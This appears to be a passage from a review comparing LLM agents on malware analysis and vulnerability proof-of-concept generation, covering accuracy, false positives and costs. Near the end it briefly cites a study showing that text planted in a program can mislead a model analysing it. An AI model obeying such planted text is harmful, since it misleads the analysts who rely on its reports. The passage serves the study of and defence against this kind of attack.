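|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.6% | 67.6% | 75 | 37 | $0.33 |
| Malaika | GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 42.1% | 64 | 57 | $1.67 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 56.2% | 56 | 41 | $0.96 |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.3% | 19.7% | 46 | 171 | $0.34 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.3% | 59.0% | 159 | 110 | $1.54 |
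| Claude Code with skill | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.7% | 15.7% | 41 | 209 | $0.42 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, Malaika found more correct techniques than Codex with GPT-5.4, at about a third of the cost. The paper's text gives the saving as 51%, but the prices it reports work out to about 66%. Malaika was also more consistent between runs. On average, 39% of the techniques it named across two runs appeared in only one of them, compared with 80% for Codex.

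Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 found more than twice as many correct techniques as Malaika, and three times as many false ones. Malaika stops investigating once its Reviewers have accepted five malicious findings, which keeps the cost down but probably limits recall.

DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 171 false positives in the Codex harness and 37 in Malaika. But GPT-5.4 was less precise and cost more in Malaika than in Codex. Malaika therefore seems to suit DeepSeek-V3.2 and may not improve other models.

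Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes to the DeepSeek-V3.2 version:

| Version of Malaika | Correct techniques | False positives | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75 | 37 | $0.33 |
| One agent instead of separate roles | 44 | 22 | $0.13 |
| Plain file browsing instead of analysis tools | 42 | 121 | $0.12 |
| No search of the technique catalogue | 45 | 97 | $0.19 |
| No Reviewer | 78 | 40 | $0.17 |

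Without the analysis tools or without the catalogue, the system reported fewer correct techniques and far more false ones. A single agent reported fewer of both. The Reviewer accounted for about half the cost but removed only about three false techniques and three correct ones.

The precision figures are rough because the answer key lists techniques documented for each malware family, and an individual app may behave differently. Qian and colleagues checked one app from the GolfSpy family by hand, comparing Malaika with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and the skill. Both found eight correct techniques. Claude Code also reported nine that were scored as false, and Malaika reported three. Three of Claude Code's nine and one of Malaika's three were real behaviours missing from the key. Most of the other errors exaggerated a correct observation. For example, the app requested access to contacts,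 the camera and text messages, and Claude Code reported that the app had gained device-administrator rights.

### When running the program confirms the answer

Some security tasks have results that are easy to check reliably. For example, a developer can confirm a reported memory flaw with an input that makes the program crash. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) presents PAGENT, an agent that generates such inputs. PAGENT first uses static analysis to identify what kind of flaw to expect and how the program can reach it. After a failed attempt, it uses dynamic analysis to see which parts of the program ran.

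With DeepSeek-V3.2, PAGENT succeeded on 130 of 203 known flaws, while an agent using GPT-5 succeeded on 56. More than half of the flaws come from GNU Binutils, a collection of programs, where PAGENT succeeded on 64 and the GPT-5 agent on 19. The difference was smaller but still large on the other 98 flaws, where PAGENT succeeded on 66 and the GPT-5 agent on 37.

Desai and colleagues report that removing dynamic analysis cut the number of successes by about 42%, which would leave roughly 75 of the 130. With the older DeepSeek-V3.1, the drop was about 25%. The contribution of static analysis is less clear. They credit it with 133% more successes than the unguided agent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 58% more for DeepSeek-V3.2, but elsewhere they give almost the same figure for DeepSeek-V3.1, 132%, as the improvement from both kinds of analysis together.

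In the comparison with GPT-5, too, the agents differed in their inputs as well as in their model and analysis. PAGENT received the location of the flaw in the code, whereas the GPT-5 agent received a written description and a list of the functions active at the crash. Output tokens cost about 33 times less with DeepSeek, according to the paper, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens each agent uses.

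*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) measured the complete model bill for 20 related tasks, in which the agent had to find the flaw itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the OpenCode harness succeeded on all 20 for $4.38, or $0.22 per success. GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded on 17 for $132.65, or $7.80 per success. These figures are more meaningful than those from *ICALL-BENCH* because a program can confirm each success by running the input.

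The test accepted any crash, even one caused by a different flaw. When the test also required that the same input not crash the repaired program, the counts were 18 and 13. Each agent attempted each task once, and the two models ran in different harnesses.

Lu and Chen also gave both agents coverage feedback in the style of PAGENT. Success rates did not change, but the cost rose to $7.37 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and $186.73 for GPT-5.5. Such feedback had more than doubled one model's score in the PAGENT experiment, but both of these models are newer than the ones tested there, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no failures left to fix.

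### Models that run on one graphics card

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the agents in these studies used models far too large for most people to run at home. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (November 2026), García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues tested models that fit on a single graphics card. They ran twelve configurations of Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, three times on each of ten known flaws. The agents received a description of the flaw and the source code, and could test inputs on a server.

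The small models solved 211 of the 360 runs, but the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. On the six easier tasks, 85% of runs succeeded. For two of these six, the reference solution is an empty file and almost any input works. On the four hard tasks, only 27 of 144 runs succeeded. The two smallest models solved none of the hard tasks, while the best configuration succeeded in 8 of its 12 runs on them. The study didn't test any proprietary model on these tasks in the same set-up, so it doesn't show how far the small models lag behind.

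The best configuration was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, stored at 8 bits per parameter. The same model at 16 bits succeeded in only 4 of 12 runs. At least part of the difference comes from speed, because the 16-bit version produced 23 tokens per second instead of 42, and seven of its runs reached the two-hour limit. It did better on the six easier tasks, succeeding in 17 of 18 runs, compared with 13 for the 8-bit version.

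Almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined had identified the vulnerable function, including the failed ones. The agents failed when they had to build an exact input file. One run submitted 243 different files, all beginning with the marker of the wrong image format. The program rejected them all before reaching the flaw, but the server's output did not explain why. Another run with the same model and settings used the correct marker from the start and succeeded with its eighth file. Coverage feedback like PAGENT's might have exposed the mistake, so these weaker agents could benefit from it more than the agents that Lu and Chen tested.

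### Where the tokens go

Failed runs used most of the tokens in the local tests. On the four hard tasks, the 117 failed runs used 94% of all tokens. The median was 7.7 million tokens for a failed run and 1.0 million for a successful one. Nearly half of the runs that submitted anything had a working file on the first attempt. From the third attempt onward, each new file had about a 3% chance of working. Stopping every run after two files would have saved many tokens, but roughly 30 of the 220 runs that eventually found a working file would have failed.

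Lu and Chen classified the purpose of each step in 200 runs. Four agents attempted ten tasks, first unaided and then with each of four methods meant to make them more efficient. Finding and understanding code took up 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and what would trigger it took another 17.3%. These shares include repeated history, so they don't measure how much of the reading was new. In 38 runs, there was no sign that the agent had tested an input, and all 38 failed.

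The four methods compressed the agent's history, ranked likely flaws in advance, reported code coverage, or provided a map of calls between functions. Lu and Chen compared each of the 160 assisted runs with the unaided run of the same agent on the same task. Both runs succeeded and the assisted one cost less in only 39 pairs (24.4%). In 14 pairs only the assisted run succeeded, and in 21 only the unaided run did. Chance may explain some of these differences because each setup ran only once.

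Extra model calls can cost more than they save. Ranking flaws in advance cut the cost of Codex's main model by 39%, but the ranking itself cost enough to raise the total by 15%. OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on all ten tasks unaided, and every method raised its total cost by 18% to 31%.

Lu and Chen then built their own interface, AVRI, to reduce repeated reading. It returns related pieces of code together and saves what the agent has established about them. On the 20 tasks with complete billing data, AVRI lowered the cost from $132.65 to $108.75 (18%) for GPT-5.5 and from $4.38 to $3.34 (24%) for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the same number of successes. Switching from GPT-5.5 in Codex to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenCode saved much more, about 97%.

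### One tool instead of many

Giving an agent fewer tools can also save money, as Yang, Yu and Desell found in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (July 2026). Their experiment used 93 computing tasks and 100 software issues, with three runs per task, and did not involve binary analysis. Agents had their usual tools, a shell plus tools for reading files, or a single tool that runs Python and shell code. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two set-ups.

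| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in success, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computing | Codex, GPT-5.5 | −6.7% | +2.5 |
| Software issues | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.4% | −1.7 |
| Software issues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | −19.9% | +0.3 |

The savings of 24.6% and 19.9% are statistically significant. Chance could explain the other two cost changes and all the changes in success.

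On the software issues, Codex saved money because one script could do the work of several commands. It made 17 tool calls per run instead of 23, while model calls stayed at about 18. Its scripts also printed only selected output, which cut the 99th percentile of output length from about 40,000 characters to 17,000 and left the model less text to process again at each later step.

Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and its output tokens rose by 40% on the software issues. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that at least one set-up failed. On the 49 issues that all three set-ups solved, the single-tool set-up cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could be due to chance.

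Removing tools does not save money by itself. For Codex on the software issues, the shell with reading tools was the most expensive of the three setups. The savings came from combining operations and keeping their output short. The same approach could help with binaries. In *ICALL-BENCH*, Claude Opus 5's index of function pointers replaced many separate searches.

### Costs outside the model bill

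Preparing the tools for a cheap model may be expensive. Desai and colleagues wrote detection rules for 12 kinds of flaw, and PAGENT needs a specially instrumented build of every program it tests. Moving Malaika to another platform would require new analysis tools and a different catalogue of techniques. This work is worthwhile for a team that analyses many similar programs, but someone with a single binary may spend less by using a stronger model in a general harness. Lu and Chen's totals exclude the cost of developing AVRI, and their comparison of the four methods excludes the computing needed to build the call maps and test the inputs.

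Local models have no fee per token, but they need hardware and time. The 360 runs by García-Carrasco and colleagues took about 100 hours of computing, or 28 minutes for each solved run. The paper calls its graphics card a consumer product, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory, far more than most home computers have. An organisation might still prefer local models because the code never leaves its own machines, which matters if the code has an unfixed flaw or belongs to a customer.

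Review can cost more than the model or the computing. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that text planted in a program can mislead a model even when the tool reports that text accurately, so reviewers of malware reports have to do more than check each claim against the tool output.

Qian and colleagues did not measure review time, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Over 20 apps, Malaika with DeepSeek-V3.2 named 112 techniques for $6.60, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 named 269 for $30.80. If a person needs five minutes to check each technique, the reviews take about 9 and 22 hours. The extra 13 hours of review for Claude Code would cost far more than the $24 difference in model cost. However, Claude Code also named 84 more correct techniques, so it may be worth the extra review when missing a behaviour would do serious harm.
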